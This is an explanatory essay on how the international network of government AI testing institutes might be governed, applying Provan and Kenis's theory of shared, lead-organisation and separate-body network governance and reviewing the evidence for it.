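# Which governance form suits international networks of AI safety institutes

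## The institutes' network and three ways to run a network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI systems and try to find better ways to test them. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. "AI safety institute" is still the usual term for such a body, although several members have dropped "safety" from their names.

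No member of the network can give orders to another, but someone still has to call meetings, decide what the group works on next, settle disagreements and speak to outsiders. Those jobs can be shared out in more than one way. Scholars of public administration have studied the same problem in networks of clinics, charities and small firms. They have named the options and developed a theory about when each is likely to succeed.

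### What an AI safety institute does

The first institutes came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley in November 2023. The UK and the US announced theirs that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that all three were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI systems and had no power to regulate.

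The institutes' work centres on evaluations, in which staff give an AI model a set of tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. The UK institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, supply expert knowledge of chemistry or biology for harmful ends, or take long sequences of actions in ways people would find hard to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards. Araujo and colleagues describe three functions around this testing. The institutes do research, much of it on the tests themselves. They write or contribute to standards, which range from loose guidelines to rules that feed into regulation. They also cooperate with companies and academics at home and with institutes in other countries.

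The institutes have always differed considerably in size. As of October 2024, the British one had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development and planned to draw on its partners' evaluations. Only the UK had published much on concrete evaluations. The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems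 and to help industry write voluntary standards.

An institute without regulatory power cannot fine a company, order it to hand over a model or stop a release, so it has to ask for cooperation. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses may face stricter measures later. They also think the lack of power has helped the institutes stay small, quick and out of some political fights. They present these views as opinion, and the institutes were less than a year old at the time.

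In the US, the difference between a request and a requirement has since become less clear. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes an order that asks AI companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before their public release. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, from September 2026, treats the administration's pre-release review as voluntary in name only. If that is right, American companies are under real pressure to submit their models, but it comes from the administration rather than from any regulatory power held by CAISI.

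The main exception is the EU AI Office, the European Union's member body. It runs evaluations and meets the other institutes as an equal, but it is also a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is less certain how fully the Office can use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended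 at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

So one of the ten, the Office, can compel companies to open their models to it, while the typical institute relies on persuasion. This difference matters less in the network's own work, because the Office takes part at a technical level. Its Safety Unit wrote for the members' series of posts on evaluation practice, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution to the series.

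### The network since 2024

The idea of linking the institutes dates from the AI Seoul Summit, where governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. The ten members launched the network at a meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the network as a forum for technical expertise and sets out four areas of work. The members planned to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, build common best practices for testing, find shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test result, and include countries at all levels of development. Each of the four paragraphs begins with "we plan" and contains either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and this cautious wording lets a member hold something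 back without breaking a promise.

The members launched the network before they had settled how to run it. The American institute chaired it, but according to NIST's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the launch, the members had yet to discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence". The fact sheet also lists more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, announced that day as separate pledges from individual governments and philanthropic funders rather than as a shared fund. The network had already completed a joint trial, led by experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes. Members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and learned how much small differences in method can change the result.

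The members continued joint testing through the following year. In July 2025 they published an exercise on AI agents, which work out their own steps towards a goal and use software tools to take them. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

The new name came in December 2025, when the members met in San Diego beside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the change for the news service MLex on 8 December. The UK government confirmed it the next day in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which described it as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement. There is some dispute over whether the members' goals changed along with the name.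 The UK also became Network Coordinator, a different title from that of chair, which the US had held at the launch. The announcement describes the job only in general terms, as helping to shape work on rigorous measurement around the world. The US stayed closely involved, with CAISI hosting the San Diego meeting.

In February 2026 the members published what they had and had not agreed on there. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus, including that an evaluation needs a clear objective and that others should in principle be able to repeat it. It also lists five open questions, such as how much detail evaluators should publish when it might help someone do harm. The members planned to discuss these questions at the India AI Impact Summit.

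Their latest publicised meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, with companies and civil society groups present. The network's first best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), came out at the same time and covers automated evaluation of large language models. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that in these evaluations, software puts questions to the model by a repeatable method and scores each answer without direct human judgement, often using a second model. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*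 (2026), the members will next agree further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

UK AISI gave no date there for another meeting, and it is unclear who will organise it. The February post refers to the UK's role as "Network Coordinator in 2026", which suggests a one-year term, but UK AISI named no coordinator for 2027 in either post.

### Three forms of governance

In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), the public management scholars Provan and Kenis try to explain why some networks of organisations achieve more than others, and they argue that much depends on how a network is run. Their examples come mostly from health and social services, business and local government.

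They define a goal-directed network as a group of three or more legally independent organisations that work together towards a shared goal as well as their own. This excludes a contract between two organisations and a web of contacts that grew up by chance. The institutes' network meets the definition. Each institute answers to its own government, and the ten set up the network deliberately, with the stated purpose of building common ways to test AI.

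Provan and Kenis define governance as the arrangements by which a network allocates resources and coordinates joint action across the whole membership. They distinguish it from operational links, which often connect just two members. When two institutes sign an agreement to exchange research, as several pairs among the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan have done, they create an operational link. Choosing the subject of the network's next best-practice document is governance. The distinction matters because a network can have many working contacts between pairs of members and still have nobody who makes decisions for the whole network.

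Some researchers had been reluctant to discuss governance in networks because the word implies hierarchy and networks are supposed to be cooperative. Provan and Kenis reply that a network with a purpose needs governance more than most, because it has no owner or boss and its members follow the rules only by choice. Governance has to keep members contributing, deal with their conflicts and make sure they use common resources well.

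A network's governance can take three forms. The members can all deal with each other directly, or governance can be brokered, meaning that it runs through one central organisation. The broker can be a member or an outsider. To see how the forms differ in practice, suppose that five charities in one town serve meals to homeless people, each on a different night, and want to coordinate.

Under **shared governance** there is no broker. The five managers meet every month, agree the rota among themselves and take turns writing the minutes. Members make decisions together and have roughly equal power over them, even when some are much bigger or richer than others. A few members may handle the paperwork for the rest, but in principle no single body represents the network, so an outsider who wants the network's view has to wait for the members to agree on one.

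A **lead organisation** is a broker that is also a member. For example, the largest of the five charities, which owns the kitchen and the vans, might draw up the rota and apply for the council grant while still serving its own meals. All the main activities and key decisions go through the lead organisation, so it holds more power than the other members. It may pay the running costs itself, collect contributions or look for outside funding. Sometimes the members choose a leader because it seems efficient, and sometimes a funder requires one. Provan and Kenis cite police departments in community policing and big film studios in movie production. They note that the network's goals may be close to the leader's own, which may suit the other members less well.

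With a **separate administrative body**, the broker is not a member of the network. The five charities pool some money and hire a coordinator who does none of the cooking and only keeps the arrangement going. Provan and Kenis call this a network administrative organisation, or NAO. It can be one person, as here, or an office with a director, staff and a board. If there is a board, some or all of the members sit on it and handle strategy, while the director makes day-to-day decisions. The members may create the body themselves, or a government may impose it when the network begins. In one of the article's examples, a non-profit body guided each of two networks of for-profit wood-processing firms.

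Many real arrangements fall in between. One member may take on a few governing tasks and leave the others to the group, or small clusters of members may divide the tasks among themselves. A member called "chair" or "coordinator" might therefore be a true lead organisation, or might only be taking its turn at arranging meetings. A better test than the title is whether the main decisions go through that member or it only records them.

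Provan and Kenis argue that the right choice among the three forms depends on how widely the members trust each other, how many of them there are, how far they agree on goals and what skills the joint work demands.

The institutes' network has an industry counterpart, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 so that leading AI companies could cooperate on safety. Unlike the institutes, its members compete for customers. The ten government testing bodies or the handful of companies could each run their network together, let one member lead it, or hand it to a separate body.

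## How the best form depends on trust, size, goals and skills

Provan and Kenis do not think any of the three forms is best in general. They say a form works if it helps the network achieve results that its members could not normally achieve alone, which they call network effectiveness. Managers often choose a form by copying another network, repeating what they did last time or following their own taste. Provan and Kenis argue that a form chosen only in this way has a limited chance of success, because it may not suit the network's circumstances.

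In their theory, shared governance becomes less likely to succeed and a broker becomes more useful as trust becomes sparser, membership grows, agreement on goals weakens or the work demands more skill. It is harder to say which kind of broker is best, because a lead organisation and a separate administrative body suit different combinations of these conditions.

### Trust and size

Provan and Kenis borrow a definition of trust as a willingness to make yourself vulnerable to others because you expect them to mean well or behave well. Most earlier research looked at trust between two partners, but Provan and Kenis argue that the important thing for a network is how widely trust is spread. Trust need not be deep, but a few close partnerships are not enough for shared governance, because any member may have to settle something with any other.

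Trust density measures this spread. It is the number of pairs of members that trust each other divided by the number of all pairs. A network of n members has n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each member can pair up with n−1 others and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. Lizardo and Jilbert (2023) give the same formula for ties of any kind in their textbook *Social Networks*. Their chapter *Basic Graph Metrics* explains density as the chance that two members picked at random have a tie. Trust can also run one way, which makes n(n−1) links possible. Provan and Kenis care whether members return each other's trust, so it makes sense to count a pair only when trust runs both ways.

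A network of five members has 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. If the members of nine pairs trust each other, trust density is 9/10, or 0.9. A network of twelve members has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If the members of fifteen pairs trust each other, trust density is 15/66, or about 0.23. The larger network has more trusting pairs, but two of its members picked at random will probably not trust each other.

Shared governance needs a high density of trust among members. A network run by a lead organisation can work with a low density, because it is essentially a set of two-way relationships between the leader and each other member. A network run by a separate administrative body falls in between, because its members must supervise the body's staff together and can hardly do that without some trust in one another.

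The number of members matters partly for the same arithmetical reason. Provan and Kenis think shared governance is most likely to work with fewer than six to eight members, a figure from research on small groups, though they stress that no number is correct for every network. In larger networks, members tend either to ignore important problems or to spend a lot of time coordinating. Distance makes this worse, since members who are far apart cannot often meet in person.

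The number of potential relationships in a network grows roughly with the square of its membership, although Provan and Kenis write that it "increases exponentially." Six members form 15 pairs, twelve form 66 and twenty-four form 276. If growth were exponential, each new member would multiply the number of pairs by a fixed factor. The number of pairs still grows much faster than the membership, which is enough to support their argument. But the increase is gradual, and it gives no reason to expect shared governance to collapse suddenly at the ninth member.

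A broker cuts the number of relationships that governance depends on. A network of twelve needs eleven links if one member leads the others, or twelve if a separate administrative body runs it. Both forms can therefore handle more members than shared governance. Provan and Kenis expect the separate body to cope best with the largest networks, because it has its own administrative structure. They also expect widespread trust among members to raise the limit for any form, so a very trusting group of ten might govern itself in a way that a suspicious group of seven could not.

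On these two conditions, shared governance should suit the network of five, because it is small and nearly every pair of members trusts each other. The network of twelve is too big and has too little trust for shared governance. Twelve is presumably a moderate number, which would suit either kind of broker, but the low density of trust points to a lead organisation.

However, Provan and Kenis say that a lead organisation suits trust that is both sparse and highly centralised, and density measures only the sparseness. The fifteen trusting pairs might include one member whom all eleven others trust, with four more pairs elsewhere. That member would be the obvious leader. The density would also be 0.23 if six members all trusted each other and the other six trusted nobody, but any leader would then have to govern at least six members with whom it had no mutual trust. Someone choosing a form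 for this network would therefore need to know who trusts whom as well as how many pairs do.

### Goals and skills

Goal consensus is agreement on what the network should achieve and how. It does not require the members to be alike. Organisations with similar aims may find cooperation harder, because they compete and are reluctant to share information. Consensus is also separate from trust, which comes from reputation and past dealings. The managers of two meal charities might trust each other after years of working together and still disagree over whether their group should serve more meals or campaign for more housing.

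When consensus on goals is high, members can govern the network together, since each can contribute in its own way without much conflict. When it is moderately low, Provan and Kenis favour a lead organisation, which makes most of the decisions, so the work can go ahead although the members would not have agreed on it. They doubt that this lasts, because members who are only partly committed to the goals may not stay. When consensus is moderately high, they favour a separate administrative body. It depends on a core of committed members, often those on its board, while its staff work with the rest every day to settle conflicts and keep them interested. The members may all want a network and an office to run it but agree only modestly on what it should do.

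If there is almost no agreement on goals, a network may have little point. Provan and Kenis also note that conflict can stimulate innovation, but they do not include this in their predictions.

A network's need for skills, or network-level competencies, depends on how closely its members' tasks are linked and on its dealings with the outside world. If five charities each cook on a different night, they need little more than a rota. If one charity buys the food, another cooks it and a third delivers it, a mistake by any of them affects the others, and somebody has to check quality and settle disputes. A network may also need protection from outside shocks, such as a funding cut or a new regulation, and someone to lobby, raise money, recruit members and build its reputation.

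Under shared governance, this work falls on members who may not have the skills for it. A small charity, for example, may have nobody who can write a grant application. A lead organisation is usually better placed, but it developed its skills for its own purposes and may not want to pay for new ones that mainly benefit the others. A separate body's staff are employed to build whatever skills the network needs, although the body may be small and short of money. A separate body also gives a demanding funder one office to deal with. Provan and Kenis therefore match a low need for shared skills with shared governance, a moderate need with a lead organisation and a high need with a separate body.

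### The predictions and the idea of fit

Provan and Kenis's predictions for all four conditions are as follows.

| Form | Trust | Members | Agreement on goals | Need for shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Most pairs trust each other | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Few pairs trust each other, and trust centres on one member | A moderate number | Moderately low | Moderate |
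| Separate administrative body | A moderate share of pairs trust each other, and members monitor the body | A moderate number to many | Moderately high | High |

They also state each row as a formal proposition that the form will be most effective when all four conditions in the row hold. P2 covers shared governance, P3 a lead organisation and P4 a separate administrative body.

Network size and the need for skills rise from the top row to the bottom, but trust and agreement do not. Trust and agreement are highest under shared governance, lowest under a lead organisation and in between with a separate body. The rows are therefore not steps towards a separate body as the most advanced form. A large network that needs many skills but has little trust or agreement does not match any row.

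Provan and Kenis call the match between a form and its conditions "fit". Under proposition P1, a form is less likely to work the more conditions it violates and the more severely it violates them. A network with a poor fit may achieve little, break up or change its form. For instance, shared governance is a mild misfit for a group of nine that meets the other three conditions. Provan and Kenis would expect it to fail in a group of forty with little trust and constant quarrels about goals.

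This idea of fit comes from *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory*, by the management scholars Robert Drazin and Andrew Van de Ven (1984), which compared several ways of testing whether an organisation's design suits its circumstances. One way is to test each feature of the design separately. Another, the systems approach, is to describe an ideal profile across all the features and measure how far a real organisation is from it. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps on each feature. Every feature counts equally, and two organisations at the same distance from the ideal should perform equally well, whichever features differ from it.

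Drazin and Van de Ven tried these methods on data from 629 work units in employment offices in California and Wisconsin. They looked at eleven features, such as how standardised the work was and how staff resolved conflicts. When they measured separately how far each feature was from what suited the unit's tasks, only four of the 22 correlations with efficiency and job satisfaction were statistically significant, and one of those had the wrong sign. They judged that chance could explain all four. Distance from the whole profile did better, with correlations of −0.25 with efficiency and −0.14 with satisfaction.

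These effects are modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in efficiency. The units were also parts of government departments, not networks of independent organisations. The result is still a reason to judge a form by all its conditions together, as Provan and Kenis do, but it is not evidence for their particular predictions. In *Modes of network governance revisited*, Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues (2023) considered all eight propositions to be still unverified.

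### Three tensions

Even a network with a suitable form has to be managed. Provan and Kenis describe three tensions that every network faces and predict which side each form will tend towards (propositions P5 to P7). They acknowledge that nobody had studied these tensions empirically in network governance, so the predictions rest on argument and a few cases.

**Efficiency and inclusion.** Involving every member in decisions builds trust but takes time. Shared governance favours inclusion, but members often start with enthusiasm and then burn out, until a few do most of the work and control gradually becomes more centralised. A lead organisation favours efficiency, but the other members may lose commitment and the network may come to serve the leader's needs. A separate administrative body with its own board and staff is more balanced, though it still favours efficiency and members may come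 to see it as bureaucratic.

Kenis and Provan (2009) drew a practical lesson from this in a later article, *Towards an exogenous theory of public network performance*. They argue that efficiency is the wrong criterion for judging a network under shared governance, and that a network with a lead organisation should not be expected to produce much collaboration among all its members. If a network does poorly on a criterion that its form cannot meet, that is little evidence of how well people are running it.

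**Internal and external legitimacy.** A network has internal legitimacy when its members see cooperation as proper and worthwhile, which is not obvious to organisations used to competing. It has external legitimacy when funders, governments and customers treat it as a real body rather than an occasional meeting of organisations. The two can conflict. Work that raises the network's standing may do little for individual members, and members may feel left out when somebody else deals with the funders. Shared governance favours internal legitimacy, while a lead organisation favours external legitimacy because it can use its own reputation on the network's behalf.

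Provan and Kenis expect a separate body to attend to both members and outsiders, but one at a time, and to turn to the neglected side only after a crisis. They base this on the two networks of wood-processing firms. Kenis and Provan report that one network first won over its own members, then turned to outsiders, and survived a major crisis. The other began with outsiders, never solved its internal problems and failed. These are only two cases, but both networks had the same form, so form alone cannot explain why only one survived.

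**Flexibility against stability.** Networks often appeal to people because they can adapt faster than a hierarchy. Shared governance keeps this advantage because members can join, leave and change the arrangements as they go, and it especially suits short projects. The two brokered forms favour stability, since a separate body usually has formal rules and structures, and a lead organisation may work to keep its dominant role. A 1995 study of four community mental health systems by Provan and Brinton Milward found that stability helped explain how well a network served its clients, even when money was short. Provan and Kenis think a network can have some flexibility and some stability, but only if it reviews its structure often and accepts disruptive changes when it needs them.

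### How a network changes its form

These conditions change over time. A successful network under shared governance may attract more members, and trust then becomes less widespread among them and the work needs more skill. Its managers can keep struggling with a form that suits it less and less, or they can choose another.

Provan and Kenis predict in P8 that networks mostly change governance form in one direction. A network under shared governance can move to either brokered form, a lead organisation or a separate administrative body. A network with a lead organisation is more likely to move to a separate body than to shared governance, and a network with a separate body will probably keep it.

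They give two reasons. Brokered forms create established leadership roles, which are hard to abolish, and a separate body is the most formal of these forms. The conditions that made a broker necessary are also hard to reverse, since a network seldom shrinks back to six members or recovers the close trust of its early days. A network's members still have to decide to hand control to an outside body, and some never do. Among the networks that van den Oord and colleagues reviewed, some followed the predicted path and others became less centralised.

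The prediction seems weakest on the step from a lead organisation to a separate body. Provan and Kenis argue that changes in conditions will usually favour a separate body, which is plausible for size and skills. But they also say that a separate body needs more trust and more agreement on goals than a lead organisation does, and adding members does not produce either. If a network grew while its members remained wary of each other, size and skills would favour a separate body, but limited trust and agreement on goals would favour keeping the lead organisation.

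If P8 is right, the order in which a network tries the forms matters. A network that starts with shared governance can still adopt either of the others, but one that sets up a staffed secretariat too early may be stuck with it.

### What the theory leaves open

Provan and Kenis do not explain how to weigh conditions that point to different forms. Suppose the twelve members with fifteen trusting pairs agree closely on their goals and need few shared skills. Their goals and skills suit shared governance, but their size and lack of trust suit a lead organisation. Under P1, the number and severity of violations both matter, but Provan and Kenis do not explain how to compare two mild violations with one severe one.

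Drazin and Van de Ven's distance measure squares the gaps, so large ones count for more. A three-point gap on one condition gives a distance of 3, while one-point gaps on all four give a distance of 2, which makes the single large gap the worse fit. This result assumes that the four conditions matter equally and that someone can score them all on the same scale. Provan and Kenis assume neither. Few researchers have taken up the problem since, and van den Oord and colleagues found that only seven of the 184 studies they reviewed dealt with fit at all.

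The word "moderate" is also imprecise. Shared governance begins to look doubtful at roughly six to eight members, but no figure separates the networks that a lead organisation can handle from those that need a separate body, and the two ranges overlap. Trust density has no boundary figures. A density of 0.9 is surely high and 0.23 is probably low, but a network at 0.5 could reasonably go in more than one row of the table.

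It is also unclear what should count as trust. One charity manager may trust another to keep an appointment but not to look after the donor list. Van den Oord and colleagues, including Kenis himself, think all four conditions need more exact definitions before researchers can test the theory properly.

Provan and Kenis admit that other conditions may be just as important as their four. They also let whoever is judging the network decide what counts as a good result, and different judges may disagree. When Provan and Milward compared their four mental health systems, the ranking depended on whether they asked the clients, the clients' families or the case managers. The best form may also depend on the kind of work. Provan and Kenis suggest that one form might be good for planning across a community but poor for improving services.

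## How well the theory has been tested

By 2023, Google Scholar listed more than 5,000 works that cited Provan and Kenis's article, but very few researchers had tested its predictions. Van den Oord and colleagues give the fullest account of this literature in their 2023 review, which concludes that all eight of the theory's propositions remain unverified. Kenis was one of the review's four authors, so this conclusion is unlikely to be biased against the theory.

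### What the 2023 review found

The reviewers began with 1,357 English-language journal articles that cited Provan and Kenis. They excluded 1,057 based on their titles and abstracts, including articles that did not study whole networks and articles that were mainly conceptual, descriptive or about research methods. They read the other 300 and excluded another 116, leaving 184.

Only 12 of the 184 studies examined shared governance alone, compared with 35 for a lead organisation and 50 for a separate administrative body. Another 51 examined a mixed form, some other form, or a form the researchers did not name. The remaining 36 covered more than one form, and 11 of these included all three. Researchers therefore know least about shared governance. Only one of the 12 studies looked at trust, although widespread trust is central to Provan and Kenis's case for that form.

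Only six of the 184 studies considered all four conditions. Their subjects were an ageing-research network in British Columbia, the control of an invasive species, the Dutch smart-grid industry, networks of business clusters, mental health care in Canadian regions and disaster management in India. The studies of business clusters and mental health care looked at forms of governance other than Provan and Kenis's three. Of the other four, one looked at shared governance, one at a lead organisation and two at a separate body.

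These four studies gave mixed results. The British Columbian study partly supported the prediction about trust under shared governance. Triparna Vasavada's Indian study partly contradicted the predictions about trust and goals under a lead organisation, which Vasavada attributed to how organisations in a developing country depend on others for resources. The invasive-species study supported the predictions about governance by a separate body, while the smart-grid study's results were mixed.

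A few other studies considered three of the conditions. One, on Dutch municipalities, partly supported the predictions about trust and size under a lead organisation, and two others supported the predictions for a separate body. The separate body therefore has the best record of the three forms, but that record comes from only a handful of cases. Van den Oord and colleagues describe the evidence on all the conditions as small and mostly anecdotal.

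The reviewers also report that studies link effectiveness to the two brokered forms more often than to shared governance. This may only reflect what researchers chose to study. The reviewers counted 21 studies of a single brokered form that dealt with effectiveness, and three of shared governance. But there were 85 studies of brokered forms and 12 of shared governance, so about a quarter of each group dealt with effectiveness.

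Another weakness is that 77 percent of the 184 studies observed their networks at only one point in time. Provan and Kenis predict that shared governance works where trust is already widespread, but they also think that involving everyone in decisions builds trust. A researcher who observes a successful network once and finds both shared governance and widespread trust can't tell which came first. More broadly, *Network Inference in Public Administration* (2024) argues that researchers have avoided asking how policies and programmes affect governance networks.

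The review leaves out studies that tested the same ideas without citing Provan and Kenis, and almost everything published after 2022.

### Using the theory without testing it

Many researchers use the three forms to describe a network, or use the four conditions to explain a result they already know. For example, *A process evaluation of a family planning, livelihoods and conservation project* suggests that a partnership in western Uganda succeeded because the partners, who ran the project together, were few, trusted each other and had similar goals. This is what Provan and Kenis would predict for shared governance. But it is one successful project, and the evaluators had no similar partnership with less trust to compare it with.

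*How does the external context affect an implementation processes* similarly describes care councils in Flanders, Belgium, as close to a separate administrative body, and judges that local conditions suit this form. *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019) applies the same label to Sematech, a government-sponsored research consortium in the American chip industry. These papers are evidence that the vocabulary is useful in very different settings, but they do not show whether the same networks would have done worse under another form.

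Evidence that trust improves performance does not by itself show which governance form to choose, because trust might help every network equally. Klijn et al. (2016), in *The Influence of Trust on Network Performance*, studied networks in Taiwan, Spain and the Netherlands. They cite some evidence that trust improves performance, but describe empirical studies of trust as very scarce. Provan and Kenis make the more specific claim that shared governance needs widespread trust and a lead organisation can do without it. Testing this would require comparing networks that have the same form but different amounts of trust, or different forms but the same amount of trust.

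The theory is difficult to test when nobody has measured trust. *Evaluating primary care networks in low-income and lower middle-income countries* found that most of the countries it covered used a lead organisation, usually a public one, but it found no published evidence that anyone had assessed trust within the networks.

### Comparing networks with QCA

Several researchers have compared larger numbers of networks, mostly with qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The researcher scores every case on each condition and on the outcome, lists the combinations that occur and picks out those whose cases nearly all succeed. The *Qualitative Comparative Analysis briefing* from TASO, a British higher-education research centre, explains that crisp-set QCA scores a case 1 if it has a condition and 0 if it lacks it. Fuzzy-set QCA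 allows scores in between, such as 0.8 for a case that mostly has the condition.

Suppose five networks have both a large budget and a separate administrative body, and four of them succeed. In crisp-set QCA, this combination has a consistency of 4/5, or 0.8. If ten networks in the whole sample succeed, the combination accounts for four of them, so its coverage is 4/10, or 0.4.

QCA suits a theory like Provan and Kenis's, which is about combinations of conditions and allows for several routes to success, but finding enough networks is difficult. Even if each of the four conditions is simply high or low, there are 16 combinations, or 48 once each is paired with each of the three forms. All the studies below covered fewer networks than that. The results also depend on where researchers draw the line between, for example, a small network and a large one. Thomann et al. (2022), in *Approaches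 to qualitative comparative analysis and good practices*, note that QCA is not yet as standardised as quantitative research.

Raab, Mannak and Cambré (2015, *Combining structure, governance, and context*) used crisp-set qualitative comparative analysis to study 39 Dutch crime-prevention networks called Safety Houses. They studied ten in depth and interviewed the managers of the other 29. The effective networks were at least three years old, very stable and integrated around a centre. They also had either plenty of resources or a separate administrative body.

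A separate body and money could thus substitute for each other. This fits Provan and Kenis's general idea that the value of a form depends on circumstances. However, Raab and colleagues mainly studied integration, stability, age and resources, which are not among the theory's four conditions. Van den Oord and colleagues list this work as a study of lead organisations and separate bodies, so it offers no evidence about shared governance.

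**Flemish health care.** Willem and Gemmel's *Do governance choices matter in health care networks* (2013) compared 22 networks in Flanders, most of them in psychiatric care. It is the only one of these comparisons that clearly includes all three forms, although 17 of the networks had shared governance, two had a lead organisation and three had a separate body. Willem and Gemmel interviewed one representative of each network and sent questionnaires to the member organisations. They counted a network as effective if the people in it thought it was reaching its goals.

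Six networks met this standard. Five had shared governance and one was run by a separate body, roughly 30 percent of each group. Neither of the two networks with a lead organisation met it, but two cases are too few to judge by. Willem and Gemmel found no dominant form and no combination of conditions that reliably led to success.

The study covered trust and size but not agreement on goals or the need for shared skills. Its published scores for each network still allow a rough check. Provan and Kenis would expect shared governance to do best in small, trusting networks. Four of the 17 networks under shared governance had fewer than ten partners and high trust. Two of those four were effective, compared with three of the other 13.

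The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence. If the five successes had fallen at random among the 17 networks, the group of four would have had at least two of them about a third of the time. One of the five successes also had low trust, which the theory does not predict. However, trust here means a network's average questionnaire score compared with the rest of the sample, which is not the same as trust density. A network could score well because a few members trusted the others completely.

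Wang (2016), in *Exploring the Determinants of Network Effectiveness*, used regression and fuzzy-set QCA to study 22 neighbourhood networks of public, business and civic organisations in Beijing. In these small networks, dense ties among members mattered more than a strong centre, which is broadly what Provan and Kenis would expect of small networks under shared governance. But neither density nor centralisation was necessary or sufficient for success, and density of ties is only a rough guide to density of trust. Van den Oord and colleagues classify all these networks as shared governance, so again there was no other form to compare them with.

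Another comparison, of 13 mature health-promotion networks, found that structure and management dominated the combinations that led to success. Van den Oord and colleagues list it among the studies of separate administrative bodies. It may help the managers of such networks, but it cannot show whether the networks would do better under another form.

**American schools.** *Network Effectiveness in Context* (Shumate, Dougherty and colleagues, 2021) uses the most demanding measure of success of these studies. It compares 26 education networks in 11 US states, arranged in 13 pairs from similar communities. It tests whether reading scores and high school graduation rates improved more than the trend in the rest of the state would predict, rather than asking members whether their network was working. For 18 of the 26 networks, the results were indistinguishable from the trend.

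In a fuzzy-set QCA, three combinations of conditions were associated with better results. Four networks helped their members learn better methods and also coordinated services around each pupil, and their form of governance made no difference. Three networks had decentralised governance, concentrated on running projects and worked in less poor communities. The third combination covers only Voyage in North Carolina, which had 36 members, decentralised governance and a poor community. Together the three combinations had a consistency of 0.92 and a coverage of 0.86.

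Centralised governance was part of none of these combinations, but it appeared in four of the six that went with failure. This is weaker evidence against Provan and Kenis, who would expect a network of 36 to need a broker, than it seems, because Shumate and colleagues sorted networks into centralised and decentralised rather than into the three forms. Voyage had its own non-profit organisation, which supported the members without directing them. Provan and Kenis would probably call this a separate administrative body, the form they recommend for networks with many members.

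Shumate and colleagues also treated a common agenda as one sign of centralised governance. In Provan and Kenis's theory, agreement on goals is a condition that favours shared governance, so a test would have to measure it separately from governance form, which the study does not do. Nor does the study measure trust. It is still good evidence that networks often achieve little and that decentralised ones can succeed.

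Money matters in several of these comparisons, although it is not one of the four conditions. Wang found that resources were almost always necessary for success in Beijing. In the Dutch study, a network without resources needed a separate body. Three of the 13 American networks in poorer communities were effective, compared with five of the 13 elsewhere. According to Shumate and colleagues, Provan and Milward's 1995 study of mental health systems found that resources were necessary but not sufficient. These findings don't prove that money matters more than the choice of form, but a network short of money may fail under any of the three forms.

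### Does the theory apply to governments?

Even a well-tested theory about local services might not hold for a network of government institutes. Of the 142 studies in the 2023 review that covered a single country, 116 came from Europe or North America. The United States accounted for 36, Kenya and Singapore for two each, and Japan and South Korea for none. Of the studies that covered a single sector, 40 percent concerned health and social work. But the review also includes 42 studies of networks in more than one country, some of them networks of European regulators, whose tasks and organisation are closer to those of the institutes.

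Provan and Kenis have in mind legally independent organisations that can choose their own goals and partners, but an AI safety institute answers to a minister, who may change its instructions at any time, as the US Commerce Secretary did with CAISI in June 2025. The staff of two institutes may trust each other after a year of joint testing while their governments are in a trade dispute, and it is unclear whether a researcher should then count the pair as trusting. The same problem arises with goals, because scientists may agree on what to test while their ministries disagree about the purpose of the tests.

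Another difference is that the institutes' network has no authority above its members. The government of Flanders urged health care organisations to form networks and often paid for them, and Willem and Gemmel report that funders often required a coordinator, contracts and set procedures. Nobody can require this of ten governments. If they want a secretariat, they must agree to create it and fund it themselves, and any of them can refuse.

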